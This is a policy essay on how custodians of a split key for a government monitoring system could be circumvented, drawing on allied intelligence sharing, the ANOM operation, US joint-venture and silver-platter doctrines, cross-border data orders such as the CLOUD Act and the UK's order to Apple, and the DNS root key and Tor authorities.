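Four of the five judges in the minority wrote a joint dissent in *Case of Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (Lemmens, Vehabović and colleagues, 2021). They agreed with the principle but objected that a rule forbidding circumvention needs somebody to make sure that officials obey it. The majority relied on approval by the Secretary of State, who belongs to the same government as the agencies. The dissenters wanted a body independent of the government to approve each request beforehand.

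Their case looks strong beside the rest of the judgment. According to the press release from the European Court of Human Rights, *UK surveillance regime* (2021), the judges unanimously found that Britain's own bulk interception violated the right to privacy, partly because a minister, rather than an independent body, authorised it. Britain therefore needed independent approval for its own bulk interception, but only a minister's approval to ask an ally for intercepts. The UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression had warned the court that lower standards for foreign material could lead states to outsource their surveillance.

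The majority may have had a practical worry about alliances. France, which intervened in the case, told the judges that partners might stop sharing intelligence unless the receiving state could guarantee confidentiality. France relied on the third-party rule, under which an agency may not pass on a partner's information without the partner's consent. Agencies have good reasons for the rule, since a careless disclosure can expose a source. But the rule also means that a body overseeing one agency may need a foreign agency's permission to see the information it is supposed to review, unless the law makes an exception.

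### Germany and Denmark: partners with their own targets

The German and Danish cases involve a different weakness. In both, the main complaint is that the United States used a partnership to collect intelligence that the host country should not have helped it get.

Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, searched intercepted communications for the NSA using search terms the NSA supplied. In 2015 journalists revealed that the cooperation had extended to spying on European companies, some of them German. Deeks notes that commentators accused Germany of hypocrisy because its government had complained about American spying. The government appointed a former federal judge, Kurt Graulich, to examine nearly 40,000 search terms that the BND had rejected, and he concluded that the NSA had broken the terms of the cooperation agreement. The BND evidently exercised some restraint, but it could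 only reject search terms that its staff recognised as improper.

The Danish evidence is weaker, because the spying on politicians remains an allegation, though a detailed one. In May 2021 Denmark's public broadcaster, DR, reported that the NSA had used a joint arrangement for tapping internet cables to spy on politicians in Germany, France, Norway and Sweden, including Angela Merkel. DR relied on anonymous sources who described a secret internal report by the Danish Defence Intelligence Service. That December a commission of inquiry found no basis for criticisms that Denmark's oversight board had made of the service in 2020. The commission published its conclusions but kept its full report classified, so outsiders cannot tell how far it contradicts DR's account.

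If DR was right, Danish officials had let a partner use Danish cables to spy on Denmark's neighbours. Abbott's warning that allies remain free to follow their own national interest would then apply to the access they are given as well as to information.

### When partners restrain each other

Deeks argues that the familiar account of allied services helping each other escape their own laws leaves out peer constraint, the pressure that one state's agency puts on a partner agency to respect legal limits. An agency that wants a partner's help has to accept the partner's conditions, which may come from a law that would not otherwise bind the agency.

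British intelligence services attached conditions to intelligence they gave the United States and asked for assurances that any resulting action would be humane and lawful. They did so even before September 2001, when the American target was Osama bin Laden. Britain also restricted the use of its airbases and airspace for renditions, which are secret transfers of suspects between countries. A British parliamentary committee reported that the Americans had dropped some planned renditions after the Security Service expressed concern.

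German officials gave their American counterparts the phone number of a German citizen in Pakistan who had boasted of planning a suicide attack, and the address of a café he visited. The United States reportedly used the information to kill him with a drone. The German interior ministry then told its domestic intelligence service to stop supplying information that would help the United States locate German citizens and use force against them. Germany shared other information on the condition that the Americans use it only to arrest suspects.

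Pressure from partner governments also helped to end the CIA's secret prison programme. A US Senate report found that public revelations or pressure from the host government had forced the agency to move detainees out of all but one of the countries where it ran these prisons. By 2006 the CIA thought the programme could collapse, and the United States closed the prisons soon afterwards.

These examples are evidence that partners sometimes refuse and that their refusal sometimes matters. Deeks also acknowledges limits. Few services are likely to impose such conditions, and most of those belong to Western democracies. The conditions are often unwritten and not legally binding, and a powerful state can reject them or turn to another partner. For example, Britain feared that American spy flights from a British base in Cyprus were helping the Lebanese authorities find militants they might mistreat.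 It repeatedly asked for full details of the flights, but the United States refused to provide them.

Deeks writes in a footnote that partners are unlikely to have much effect on US electronic collection, because the United States can collect so much by itself. This is the limit that matters most for a monitoring system. Partners are more likely to check outright abuse, or particular uses of what the United States has collected. Most of the successful examples do concern detention and killing, where a partner controls an airfield or knows where somebody is.

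Peer constraints also tend to protect the constraining state's own people. The German ban covered German citizens. A leaked agreement required Israel to handle intercepts it received from the NSA under American rules and to destroy any communication to or from a US official. In the monitoring example, the foreign state would be protecting another country's residents, and it has much less interest in them.

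Deeks's argument relies too heavily on official denials of circumvention. The NSA said that it did not ask partners to do what American law forbade it to do, and Canadian officials said that using the United States to get round Canadian privacy law would attract the attention, "and likely ire", of their review bodies. The Canadian denial comes from a 2011 book. By then CSIS had been asking allies to intercept Canadians' communications for two years without the court's knowledge, and the review committee that examined the practice believed the warrants covered it.

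### The cost of refusing an ally

A service finds it harder to refuse a partner it depends on. Deeks similarly predicts that a partner's constraints on a state will be strongest when that state badly needs the help and has few alternatives. A 2016 official review in New Zealand found that the country's Security Intelligence Service received about 170 foreign reports for every one it gave a partner. The ratio doesn't measure the reports' value, and a few from New Zealand on the Pacific might be very useful to Washington. But a service that receives so much more than it gives has a lot to lose by insisting on a legal objection, and it would know this even if its partner made no threat.

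Even so, some partners have recently become more careful about what they share. In October 2025 the heads of the two Dutch intelligence services told the newspaper *de Volkskrant* that they had begun to share less with the United States in some cases. In November 2025 CNN reported, citing unnamed sources, that Britain had stopped passing on information about boats suspected of smuggling drugs in the Caribbean because it believed that American strikes on them were illegal. The US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, called the story false. If the report was accurate, it is a good example of peer constraint between two very close allies, and it fits the pattern of the older cases, since Britain was objecting to lethal force and went on sharing other intelligence.

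NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo suggests that a partner's objection carries most weight when its consent is necessary. Deeks describes how every NATO government had to approve each target, so the one with the narrowest reading of the law of war could rule a target out. If a country refused the CIA a flight or a prison, the agency could try another country. The ministry in the monitoring example is more like the CIA, because it can go ahead despite a refusal from any two custodians.

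### From allied services to custodians

The argument that five custodians will fail because five allied democracies could not keep their surveillance limits separate depends on several premises, and the evidence for them is uneven.

It first assumes that formally separate bodies have worked together to do what one of them had no authority to do. The Canadian judgments establish this for one programme aimed at people whom a court had already considered. This refutes the idea that formal separation guarantees independent limits. But one programme gives no basis for estimating how often this kind of cooperation happens, and the British rulings and the allegations about Denmark add little evidence.

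The inference also assumes that the partnership itself was responsible, rather than a few rogue officials. Here the Canadian evidence is good. Senior managers approved the requests, lawyers advised on them, and headquarters sent instructions to every region. The officials did not have to bribe or persuade anyone, because they were using channels that the alliance had built for exactly this kind of exchange. (Police forces have shared out surveillance work across borders too, as in the ANOM operation, which the next section covers along with the legal tests for joint action.)

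The weakest premise is that custodians would be like intelligence services. Governments built the Five Eyes so that its members would cooperate. The members share enemies and technology, deal with each other every day, and each gain when the others collect more. The designers of a key scheme can choose custodians who have none of this in common. An opposition nominee would gain nothing from a wider monitoring system and could become its target. A civil-society body that campaigns for privacy would lose its supporters if it helped the ministry. The history of the Five Eyes gives little reason to expect these two custodians to behave like GCHQ and the NSA.

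Intelligence alliances give a reason to worry about the foreign state. A government choosing a foreign custodian would naturally pick a friendly country, and friendly countries often have intelligence agreements. If the wider system would produce reports that the ministry passes to the foreign state, that state benefits from handing over its share. If it depends on the ministry's country for intelligence, it also has something to lose by refusing. An assessor who counts the shares each actor could deliver should then give the ministry two, the foreign state's and the governing-party nominee's, so the ministry would need only one of the remaining three. The designers could pick a state outside the alliance or give the share to a foreign court or data-protection authority, which has less to gain from intelligence sharing than a government does.

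The ministry could also use an alliance to bypass the custodians. The key controls changes to the ministry's own monitoring system. If the custodians refuse to add phone-location data, the ministry could ask an allied agency to collect the data and send it over. It would need no key shares, and the software would correctly show no change to the system. To prevent this, the law behind the scheme would have to treat such a request as an expansion of monitoring that needs the same three approvals. The Strasbourg dissenters argued about the British rules that a ban on circumvention is not enough without somebody to enforce it. At least one custodian outside the government would therefore need the right to see what the ministry asks its allies for and what they send unasked.

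## When the law treats two authorities as one actor

If the custodians refuse to add phone-location data and an allied agency then sends the ministry the same data, somebody has to decide whether the agency acted for itself or for the ministry. Courts have faced such questions for about a century, mostly in criminal cases, where the answer can decide whether prosecutors may use evidence. They have looked at whether one authority asked the other to act, how far it controlled the other's actions, what each knew, and whether they shared a purpose.

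### The silver platter

From 1914, US federal courts refused to admit evidence that federal officers had seized in violation of the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. But they let federal prosecutors use evidence that state or local police had seized unlawfully, because the amendment then applied only to the federal government. This became known as the silver platter doctrine, since federal officers merely accepted what others handed them.

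In 1927 the Supreme Court made two exceptions. It excluded evidence from a search that a federal agent and local police had in substance carried out together, and it excluded liquor that state troopers had seized from a car with no federal officer present. Because nothing suggested that the car's owners had broken state law, or that the troopers thought they had, the Court concluded that the troopers had acted "solely on behalf of the United States".

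That inference is useful because it requires no proof of a request, but it works only where the second authority had no reason of its own to act. If the troopers had named a plausible state offence, they could have said they were acting for the state, even if a federal agent had telephoned them that morning.

The U.S. Supreme Court ended the doctrine in *Elkins v. United States* (1960). Police in Oregon had searched a man's home for obscene films and found wiretapping equipment instead. Two Oregon courts held the search unlawful. While the state case was going on, federal agents with their own warrant collected the equipment from a bank where state officials had stored it. The state then dropped its case, and federal prosecutors used the equipment to convict the man and others. The trial judge allowed the evidence because federal agents had first learned of the search from the newspaper.

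The Supreme Court gave several reasons for changing the rule. It had held in 1949 that the Constitution also forbids unreasonable searches by state officers, which removed the original ground for treating their evidence differently. It makes no difference to the victim whether a federal or state officer breaks in. The old rule also tacitly encouraged federal officers to stay away and let state officers break the law, and it undid the efforts of states like Oregon to make their own police obey it. The Court also reasoned that a court becomes an accomplice to lawbreaking when it relies on the results. It admitted that nobody had statistics showing that excluding evidence reduces unlawful searches.

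After *Elkins*, a defendant no longer had to prove any link between the two police forces. The federal judge asked only whether the search would have been unlawful if federal officers had carried it out, so two forces with a tacit arrangement gained nothing from leaving no record of it.

### Foreign police and the joint venture test

American courts have not extended this approach to foreign police, whom the US Constitution does not restrain. They generally admit evidence from searches that foreign officials carry out in their own countries, unless the conduct shocks the judicial conscience or the search was a "joint venture". A defendant can prove a joint venture by showing that American officials substantially participated in the search or that the foreign police acted as their agents.

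The June 2026 ruling in *United States v. Spearman* by the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, shows how demanding the test is for treating two authorities as one actor. William Spearman ran a large website for sharing child abuse images on a network that hides its users' internet addresses. A foreign police agency, which the judgment does not name, sent the FBI an internet address linked to the site's management. The agency said it had obtained the address lawfully but did not explain how. The address led to Spearman's home in Alabama.

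Spearman argued that the only way to find the address was to plant code on his computer, which the FBI would have needed a warrant to do. He alleged that the foreign agency had planted it as the FBI's partner, and that the FBI knew and acquiesced. Even supposing that the FBI had supplied the code, the judges held that sharing technology and usernames was cooperation, not agency. Spearman had not alleged that the FBI ordered the search, helped carry it out, or supplied the code so that the foreign agency could do what the FBI could not.

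Spearman wanted a hearing to find out what the two agencies had done, but the court grants one only to a defendant who can already allege specific details. The agencies hold those details and can keep them out of any document a defendant is likely to see. According to the judgment, the Eleventh Circuit has never found a joint venture in a search abroad, even in a case where American agents were present.

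A failed joint venture claim is poor evidence that two agencies acted independently, since the test can miss any involvement short of ordering the search or taking part in it. The FBI may well have had nothing to hide, because it had obtained warrants to use similar code against other users of the site and so had a lawful route available.

A defendant can also fail at an earlier stage. According to Midpage's summary of *United States v. Loera*, a judge refused to exclude evidence from servers in the Netherlands partly because the defendant had not testified under oath that he had a legitimate expectation of privacy in them. Someone accused of running a criminal network has good reason to avoid such testimony, since it could link him to the servers.

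### Sham prosecutions

The Fifth Amendment forbids trying a person twice for the same offence. A federal jury acquitted Alfonse Bartkus of robbing a savings institution. Within weeks Illinois charged him with the same robbery, convicted him and sentenced him to life in prison. In *Bartkus v. Illinois* (1959), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four, because Illinois and the United States were separate sovereigns enforcing separate laws.

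The majority left room for an exception if a state prosecution were a sham and a cover for a federal one. It found no sham here, although the FBI agent on the case had given Illinois all his evidence, including some he gathered after the acquittal. Justice William Brennan argued in dissent that federal officials had asked for the second prosecution, secured the witnesses and guided the case throughout. The two sides had the same record but disagreed about how much help one government can give before the other stops acting for itself.

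Lower courts have since read the exception narrowly. They ask whether one government so dominated the other's prosecutors that those prosecutors had almost no will of their own. A request is not enough, and neither is a shared purpose, since both governments usually want a conviction. The defence had a rare success in Virginia in 1991, when a federal judge dismissed charges because the same lawyer had acted for the state and then for the United States. That overlap was easy to prove, but the defence would probably have lost if a different lawyer in another office had followed the first one's advice.

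In *Gamble v. United States* (2019), the Supreme Court upheld the separate-sovereigns rule by seven votes to two. Terance Gamble cited *Elkins* and argued that the rule should likewise have fallen once the ban on double trials applied to the states. The Court answered that the silver platter doctrine had depended on state searches not violating federal law, whereas two sovereigns' laws still create two offences. Gamble did not claim that either prosecution was a sham, so the decision left the *Bartkus* exception unchanged.

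### States that help each other

Under international law, a state that helps another state commit a wrongful act is responsible for its help if it knows the circumstances that make the act wrongful, and if the act would also have been wrongful had the helper done it. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out this rule in 2001 in Article 16 of its articles on state responsibility, and the International Court of Justice accepted it as customary law in 2007. In its commentary, the Commission adds that the helper must intend to facilitate the act and that the help must contribute significantly to it. Lawyers still disagree about whether knowledge alone should be enough.

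Article 16 doesn't require order or control, so it is broader than the joint venture test. Its weak point is the knowledge requirement, because an agency that supplies a phone number without asking what its partner will do with it can later say, perhaps truthfully, that it did not know. The last condition also matters for routing, because a treaty that only one partner has signed does not make the act wrongful for the other. If a European state's interception breached the European Convention on Human Rights, an American agency that helped would not be responsible under Article 16 for that breach, since the United States is not a party to the Convention. The interception would also have to breach a rule that binds both states.

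### The ANOM operation

Between October 2019 and June 2021, the FBI read messages from thousands of phones on ANOM, a network it secretly ran. The phones' owners believed that no police force could read their messages. An informant hoping for a shorter sentence had given the FBI an encrypted phone he was developing for criminals. He built in a master key that travelled with each message, and the network sent a hidden copy of every message to a server for the police.

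Lawfare's *Legal Tetris and the FBI's ANOM Program*, written soon after the arrests in June 2021, explains how the work was divided between countries. Lithuania's role became public later, through 404 Media's *Revealed* and then through leaked documents.

| Authority | What it did | The legal limit it faced |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | Ran the network, and read messages from phones outside the United States | Might have needed a separate American order for each phone and suspect |
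| Australian police | Tested about 50 phones in 2018, and later checked messages from phones inside the United States for threats to life | The court order for the test did not allow them to share content with foreign partners |
| Lithuanian police | Copied the messages from a server in the city of Šiauliai and sent them to the FBI every Monday, Wednesday and Friday | Needed a court order, which a judge in Vilnius signed on 3 October 2019 |

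None of the three had to carry out the whole operation under its own law. Lithuania did not review the messages before passing them on, although states that assist a foreign investigation usually check what they hand over. Lawfare suggests that Lithuania agreed to this because the FBI had more bargaining power. Lithuania could not read the messages without the FBI's help in decrypting them, and the FBI could offer it a great deal of criminal intelligence.

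The legal case for this arrangement is respectable. The FBI used a formal treaty channel and a court order from the country where the server stood. It kept American phones away from its own server to avoid accusations of using a foreign court to spy on Americans. The phones were sold only through criminal contacts, and Australian police reported that every user in the test had committed crimes with them. Lawfare concluded that the programme stood up well to legal scrutiny. Patrick Griffin, a defence lawyer, disagreed, telling 404 Media that the government knew its surveillance was unconstitutional and had "secretly co-opted" a European country to get round American privacy law.

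What the judge in Vilnius knew became an issue in September 2025. LRT's *FBI-run encrypted phone data was stored on server in Lithuania* (2025) reported, from leaked correspondence, that the FBI's draft request stated that the FBI set up and controlled the server. The final request left this out at the suggestion of Lithuanian officials. The judge's order described a server used by international criminal groups and did not mention that law enforcement controlled it.

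Althaus and Samek (2025), in *Vertrauen statt Rechtsstaat*, summarise a parallel investigation by the newspaper *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*. It found that officials had also removed the facts that the server held already decrypted messages and that the surveillance would be continuous rather than a single copy. According to the newspaper, the Lithuanian police had rented the server at the FBI's request, so the judge unknowingly gave them permission to copy their own server.

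This evidence comes from journalists who saw leaked documents, and no court has yet confirmed it. The FBI maintains that the operation was lawful, and Lithuania's prosecutors declined to comment further, citing promises of confidentiality to their partners. If the reports are right, officials of two countries worked together in the Lithuanian case to keep a fact from a judge in one of them. That deception would resemble the Canadian case, in which officials kept allied help out of their warrant applications.

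### How courts ruled on the ANOM evidence

By the four measures courts have used, the FBI and the Lithuanian police look much closer to a single actor than the two agencies in *Spearman* did. There was a written request. The FBI ran the network, and the Lithuanian police apparently rented the server for it. Both forces knew how the system worked, and both wanted arrests.

The American court did not have to decide whether Lithuania was acting for the FBI. Defendants in San Diego, all foreigners arrested abroad, asked Judge Janis Sammartino to exclude the messages. Prosecutors had declined to give them material about the unnamed third country, Motherboard reported. Sammartino refused to exclude the evidence. According to *All Extradited Distributors of ANOM Hardened Encrypted Devices Plead Guilty*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of California, she found that the Fourth Amendment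 did not apply to these defendants and that the collection did not violate the Constitution. If the amendment did not protect them from the FBI, it would not cover a country acting on the FBI's behalf either.

Some of the defendants also argued that the government's conduct was outrageous because it had created the company they were accused of helping. Courthouse News' *Defense lawyers accuse feds of outrageous conduct in mass phone-bugging sting* reported a tentative ruling against them, and the judge later denied their motions to dismiss. All eight defendants extradited by February 2025 pleaded guilty.

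An American whose messages the Australian police had read would have had a better claim, because the FBI had built the system that delivered those messages to Australia, and that looks much like substantial participation. But the Australians were looking for threats to life, and a court might well have found that reasonable.

The German courts had less information to work with. German police received messages with a link to Germany, although, as Althaus and Samek point out, German law gave them no comparable power to collect such messages themselves. The FBI would not name the country that held the server. According to FAU (2025), a case summary from the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, even the reason for the secrecy was secret. (The American press release of February 2025 did list the Lithuanian Criminal Police Bureau among the investigating agencies, without describing its role.)

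Some trial judges thought the secrecy made the messages unusable as evidence. Germany's highest criminal court, the BGH (2025), disagreed in January. It held that German judges should not measure a foreign investigation against German law, and that they may trust another state to have followed the rule of law unless facts undermine that trust. On 23 September, six days before the newspaper published its investigation, the constitutional court, the BVerfG (2025), refused to hear a complaint about the evidence. It said the relevant facts were known and did not see why the missing details of the foreign proceedings should matter.

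Althaus and Samek object that a defendant cannot defeat this reasoning, because doing so requires facts that undermine the court's trust, and the partners keep those facts secret. Even now that the press has reported them, the defence would have to persuade a German court to seek the Lithuanian files, or hope that the Lithuanian judge travels to Germany voluntarily. The journalist could confirm that the documents exist but could not prove that they are authentic, and he may refuse to identify his sources.

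The courts have practical reasons for trusting each other. Police cooperation would slow badly if German judges had to re-examine every foreign warrant. The BGH also noted that investigators had no other leads as promising. But a foreign court's decision is only as reliable as the information that court had. If the reports are accurate, German judges were relying on a judge in Vilnius whom the investigators had misled.

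The BGH (2026) had a chance to consider this in February. A court in Fulda had partly acquitted three men because they had no way to check how the FBI got the messages. On appeal, the defence claimed that prosecutors, police and the FBI had deceived the Lithuanian judges who issued and extended the order. It also said that ANOM had users only in Australia when the first judge signed. The BGH overturned the acquittals. It said that an appeal court could not investigate the new claims, and left them for the new trial court to pursue if necessary.

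### What carries over to the five custodians

These tests are narrower than a key scheme needs. Criminal courts are reluctant to treat two authorities as one because a trafficker may go free as a result. In a key scheme, if a reviewer wrongly decides that a custodian acted for the ministry, the ministry has to apply again. The scheme can therefore use a lower standard than control or agency.

It can also reverse the burden of proof. Spearman and the German defendants lost partly because only the people they accused had the records. The scheme should require the ministry and the custodians to record every contact about a request, including contacts before the file arrives, and an approval should lapse if they can't produce the record. They could still leave out a conversation, but the omission would itself be a breach, and a reviewer could act on it without proving what was said.

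In the 1927 liquor case, the troopers had no reason of their own to search the car, which showed that they were acting for another authority. The case suggests examining a custodian's reasons for approval, so a custodian should have to state what it checked and why it agreed. If the foreign state's reasons only repeat the ministry's file, a reviewer has grounds to ask whether that state made its own decision. Article 16 leaves room for states to avoid responsibility by not asking questions, and requiring a custodian to sign a statement of what it checked makes that harder.

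The overlaps that courts can prove usually involve shared people or documents. The prosecutor in Virginia had two jobs, and the leaked ANOM correspondence shows officials of two countries editing the same request. A custodian whose staff helped the ministry draft a file should not vote on it, even if nobody can show that the ministry influenced the vote.

ANOM also shows that a custodian can be independent and still useless. The judge in Vilnius apparently approved something other than what the police were doing, though nobody has suggested that she took orders from the FBI. An approval should cover only the facts in the file, and it should lapse if the ministry left out a fact that could have changed the decision, whether or not any custodian knew of the omission.

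*Elkins* offers the strongest protection against an ally who does what the custodians refused to allow. Under a similar rule, the ministry could not use any material that it would have needed three approvals to collect, whoever collected it, and nobody would have to prove that the ministry had asked the ally for it. But the American rule worked through criminal trials, and the U.S. Supreme Court quoted Justice Robert Jackson's warning that many unlawful searches never come before a court because they turn up nothing incriminating. A ministry could search location data for years without putting any of it before a judge. A rule for the ministry would therefore have to forbid keeping or searching the data at all, and the custodian who sees what allies send would need the power to have it deleted.

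## What custodians in different jurisdictions add

The foreign state is the only one of the five custodians that the ministry's government cannot prosecute, defund or abolish. Designers spread custodians across countries to give more of the shares this protection. A group of custodians has jurisdictional diversity if its members answer to different legal systems and none of those systems can compel an authorised coalition. Under a three-of-five rule, no state can force three custodians to approve. If the key must stay usable, no state should be able to stop three of them from responding either.

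The country on an organisation's letterhead is a poor guide to who can lawfully compel it. Four separate facts matter:

- The location of the hardware determines whose police can walk in and take the machine.
- The place of incorporation determines whose courts can give the organisation orders and whose parliament can change its duties.
- Ownership determines whether a court elsewhere can order a parent company to make the organisation comply.
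- The homes of the staff determine whose police can search or arrest the people who know the passwords.

Suppose custodians from five countries hold the shares of a key as follows.

| Place of incorporation | Hardware | Owner | Staff with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Virginia | Norwegian foundation | Oslo |
| Chile | Santiago | American company | Santiago |
| Kenya | Nairobi | Kenyan charity | One administrator, in Boston |
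| Singapore | Singapore | Singaporean company | Singapore |
| Switzerland | Zurich | Swiss association | Geneva |

American authorities could seize the machine in Virginia, order the Chilean body's parent company to produce its share, and search the administrator's home in Boston. They would then have three shares, so for this key the five countries amount to one jurisdiction. An assessor who checked only one column would find the United States at most once, and not at all under place of incorporation. It is safer to list, row by row, every state that could compel each custodian by any route.

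### Orders that cross borders

In December 2013 a federal magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant in a drug case for a Microsoft customer's emails, which were stored on a server in Dublin. Microsoft argued that an American warrant did not cover them and that the government should ask Ireland for help. The government replied that Microsoft's staff could retrieve the emails without leaving the United States. An appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016, because Congress had not written the statute to cover data stored abroad. Congress changed the statute while the case was before the Supreme Court, which then dismissed the case as moot.

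The CLOUD Act of March 2018 lets American authorities demand data from companies under American jurisdiction even if the data is outside the United States, as ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* explains. The data must be in the company's possession, custody or control, and investigators still need a warrant or other legal process. A company can ask a court to cancel an order that would make it break a foreign law, but the Act's own procedure for this applies only if the customer is neither American nor resident in the United States and the foreign country has an agreement with Washington.

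A French Senate inquiry asked Microsoft about this on 10 June 2025. Anton Carniaux, legal director of Microsoft France, could not guarantee that data the company held for French schools and town halls would never go to the US government, according to heise online's *Not sovereign*. ActuIA quotes the company's position: "If we are compelled, we provide the data". Carniaux added that this had never happened. The subsidiary was French and the data was in France, but the parent company was American. Other states have similar powers. A witness before the French National Assembly named China's 2017 intelligence law and section 702, an American law on collecting foreigners' communications, as routes to lawful, secret access.

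### The German data trustee

Microsoft had earlier tried to put some customers' data beyond its own reach. In 2015 it announced a separate German cloud, with Deutsche Telekom's subsidiary T-Systems as data trustee. Microsoft told its partners that the trustee worked under German law and controlled both physical and logical access to the data. According to Deutsche Telekom, Microsoft would have no access unless T-Systems or the customer granted it. Computer&Automation's *End of the German fiduciary cloud* concluded that Microsoft therefore could not have met an American demand for the data.

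This design addresses the right problem, because the CLOUD Act depends on who controls the data and Microsoft had given up control. T-Systems could also refuse access, which the Clipper custodians could not do if the form was in order. But no publicly known court case tested the arrangement. The trustee's ownership was also a possible weakness, because its parent, Deutsche Telekom, owns most of the mobile operator T-Mobile US, which gave American authorities some leverage over the parent. Nor did the arrangement prevent a German court from ordering access. Moving a key to another country only changes which state can demand it, so the designers would have had to split the key to require the consent of two states.

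The scheme ended for commercial reasons. Computer&Automation reported hardly any demand. According to Microsoft's *Welcome to Azure Germany*, the company stopped accepting new customers in August 2018 and set the closure for 29 October 2021. The notice cites changes in customers' needs and recommends new German data centres with full connections to the global network and competitive prices. The trustee's data centres had run on an isolated network, which probably made them less convenient and more expensive. Customers may worry about foreign access and still not pay to prevent it, so designers of a key scheme that needs custodians abroad should not expect users to fund those custodians voluntarily.

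### The UK's order to Apple

A state can also pressure a foreign company that sells to its residents. In January 2025 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, gave Apple a technical capability notice, a secret order requiring it to be able to supply users' data. According to The Record, Apple cannot read data protected by its Advanced Data Protection feature because the encryption keys stay on users' own devices. Apple withdrew the feature in Britain that February and challenged the order in March.

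According to Computer Weekly, a document setting out assumed facts for the Investigatory Powers Tribunal described Britain's order to Apple as covering all data that users anywhere in the world stored on iCloud. On 19 August 2025 the United States announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption* then reported a second order that covered only British users. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first case, and Apple brought another.

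In 2026 the tribunal ruled that the government had failed to show that admitting the notice existed would damage national security, according to The News International's *UK tribunal confirms government order requiring access to Apple data*. Apple argues in part that the British government may not order interception outside the United Kingdom, according to Digitec's *iCloud backdoor*. The tribunal has not yet decided whether the order was lawful and expects to hold the final hearing in 2027, so the legal reach of these notices is still unsettled.

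For a key scheme, the secrecy of the order to Apple may matter more than its outcome. Apple could not openly discuss the order, even though newspapers around the world had described it. If a state served similar notices on three custodians, none of them could lawfully warn the other two. Requiring every custodian to confirm, with each approval, that nobody has compelled it would partly solve this, because a missing confirmation would serve as the warning. Some governments might treat the omission as an unlawful disclosure, or order the custodian to confirm falsely.

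The dispute also shows one state restraining another. The United States objected when Britain's demand covered Americans, and Britain apparently issued a narrower one. Like the intelligence partners that Deeks studied, the United States was protecting its own people.

### How states combine their powers

A state that cannot compel a foreign custodian can ask the custodian's own government to do it. In criminal cases, the formal procedure is mutual legal assistance. A prosecutor drafts a request, and the justice ministry sends it to its counterpart abroad. Officials there check it against the treaty and then apply to a local court, which issues an order under local law. The evidence goes back through the same channel. Lithuania assisted the ANOM operation under such a request.

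The procedure is slow. In 2013 an expert panel advising President Obama reported that the United States took about ten months on average to answer requests. But every step is lawful, and none requires a corrupt custodian. If the ministry's country has treaties with the states of three custodians, its prosecutors could in principle obtain three shares through three foreign courts. Each court would check whether its request met the treaty's conditions, and might never learn of the other two requests.

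The treaties exist for criminal evidence, and a plan to widen a monitoring system is not a criminal investigation, so prosecutors would need a pretext, such as an inquiry into leaks from a custodian's office. Many treaties also let a state refuse requests that concern political offences or would harm its essential interests. A state that holds the share itself, rather than leaving it with a local company, can also rely on its immunity. Estonia has similar protection for the copies of government databases it keeps in Luxembourg, under a 2017 agreement that treats the server rooms much like an embassy.

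An assessor should therefore count the custodians that one state can compel by itself, then add those whose governments would normally grant that state's requests. The total can be much larger than the first count when the governments are close allies.

### Seventeen countries and two American vaults

The Domain Name System translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Its top level, the root zone, has a signing key that lets computers check whether answers are genuine. IANA, the body that manages the root zone, has outside volunteers take part whenever it uses this key. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 21 active volunteers from 17 countries, including Chile, China, Tanzania and Zimbabwe.

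Fourteen of the 21 volunteers who help protect the root zone's key are cryptographic officers, seven for each of two secure sites, and any three of a site's seven can activate the key there. The other seven volunteers hold shares of a backup, and five of them are needed to recover it, according to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025). The volunteers are unpaid, although they can claim travel costs and a stipend, and they must not come from the organisations that run the root zone. IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* asks for the broadest cultural and geographic diversity. But IANA selects and screens the volunteers, and can dismiss an officer who misses a year's ceremonies.

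Despite this diversity, the United States could probably use the key without any of them. Both sites are on American soil, in Virginia and California. ICANN's *IANA Naming Function Contract* (2016) requires the operator to be an American-owned corporation registered in California, with its main systems and backup sites in the United States. Each officer takes home a metal key to a safe deposit box rather than a key share, as IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* describes, and the credentials that activate the signing machine stay at the site. A locksmith with a court order could presumably open the boxes, and IANA's policy sets the same published PIN, 11223344, on every smartcard.

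The recovery shares are spread out, since only two of the seven holders are in the United States. That protects the backup from a thief but does not help against someone who can activate the working key.

IANA invites the volunteers to build confidence in the system, and the arrangement seems sound for that purpose. The volunteers watch every step, anyone can view the ceremonies online, and an employee who wanted to misuse the key would have to evade outside witnesses. Resisting the host government would require a different design. A 2008 US government diagram, *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, showed such a design, with several operators each holding a share of the root key. A message to a European network operators' mailing list, *DNSSEC Root Key Signing Key (KSK) for the Domain Name System*, called for moving one site to a country such as Singapore or Switzerland. A service that signs other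 parts of the system already has two of its three sites outside the United States, in what Packet Clearing House's *DNSSEC Press Conference Transcript* calls "very neutral countries".

Distance also makes it harder for custodians to meet. Domain Incite reported that lockdowns kept the officers from travelling to the Virginia site in April 2020, and that IANA moved the ceremony to California. One event had stopped custodians in many countries from doing their job, although no state was trying to block the key.

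### Tor and the League of Entropy

The Tor network hides its users' internet addresses by passing their traffic through volunteers' computers, called relays. A small group of servers, the directory authorities, votes on which relays belong to the network. If enough authorities were dishonest, they could steer users towards relays that spy on them.

In October 2026 Tor had nine voting authorities, and a relay needed five votes to get onto the list. Nothing to Hide's *Directory Authorities by Network Health* places three of them in the United States, two in Germany, and one each in the Netherlands, Canada, Sweden and Austria. No country has five, so by server location Tor passes the test that the root zone fails, but only narrowly. The United States and Germany together host five, as do the four European Union countries, whose courts routinely carry out one another's investigation orders. These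 figures cover only the servers' locations, and the operators may live elsewhere.

Tor's selection rules come closer to effective independence than the root zone's do. Tor Project's *Directory authority expectations* recommends about ten authorities, who decide among themselves whom to add or remove. No outside body should be able to dictate what they list, and only a small minority may be employees or board members of the Tor organisation. Diversity of jurisdiction is one of many aims, along with diversity of operating systems and software versions, and the document acknowledges that so small a group cannot achieve them all. The operators also need to trust one another and talk openly, which makes the network safer from attack but would also make collusion easier.

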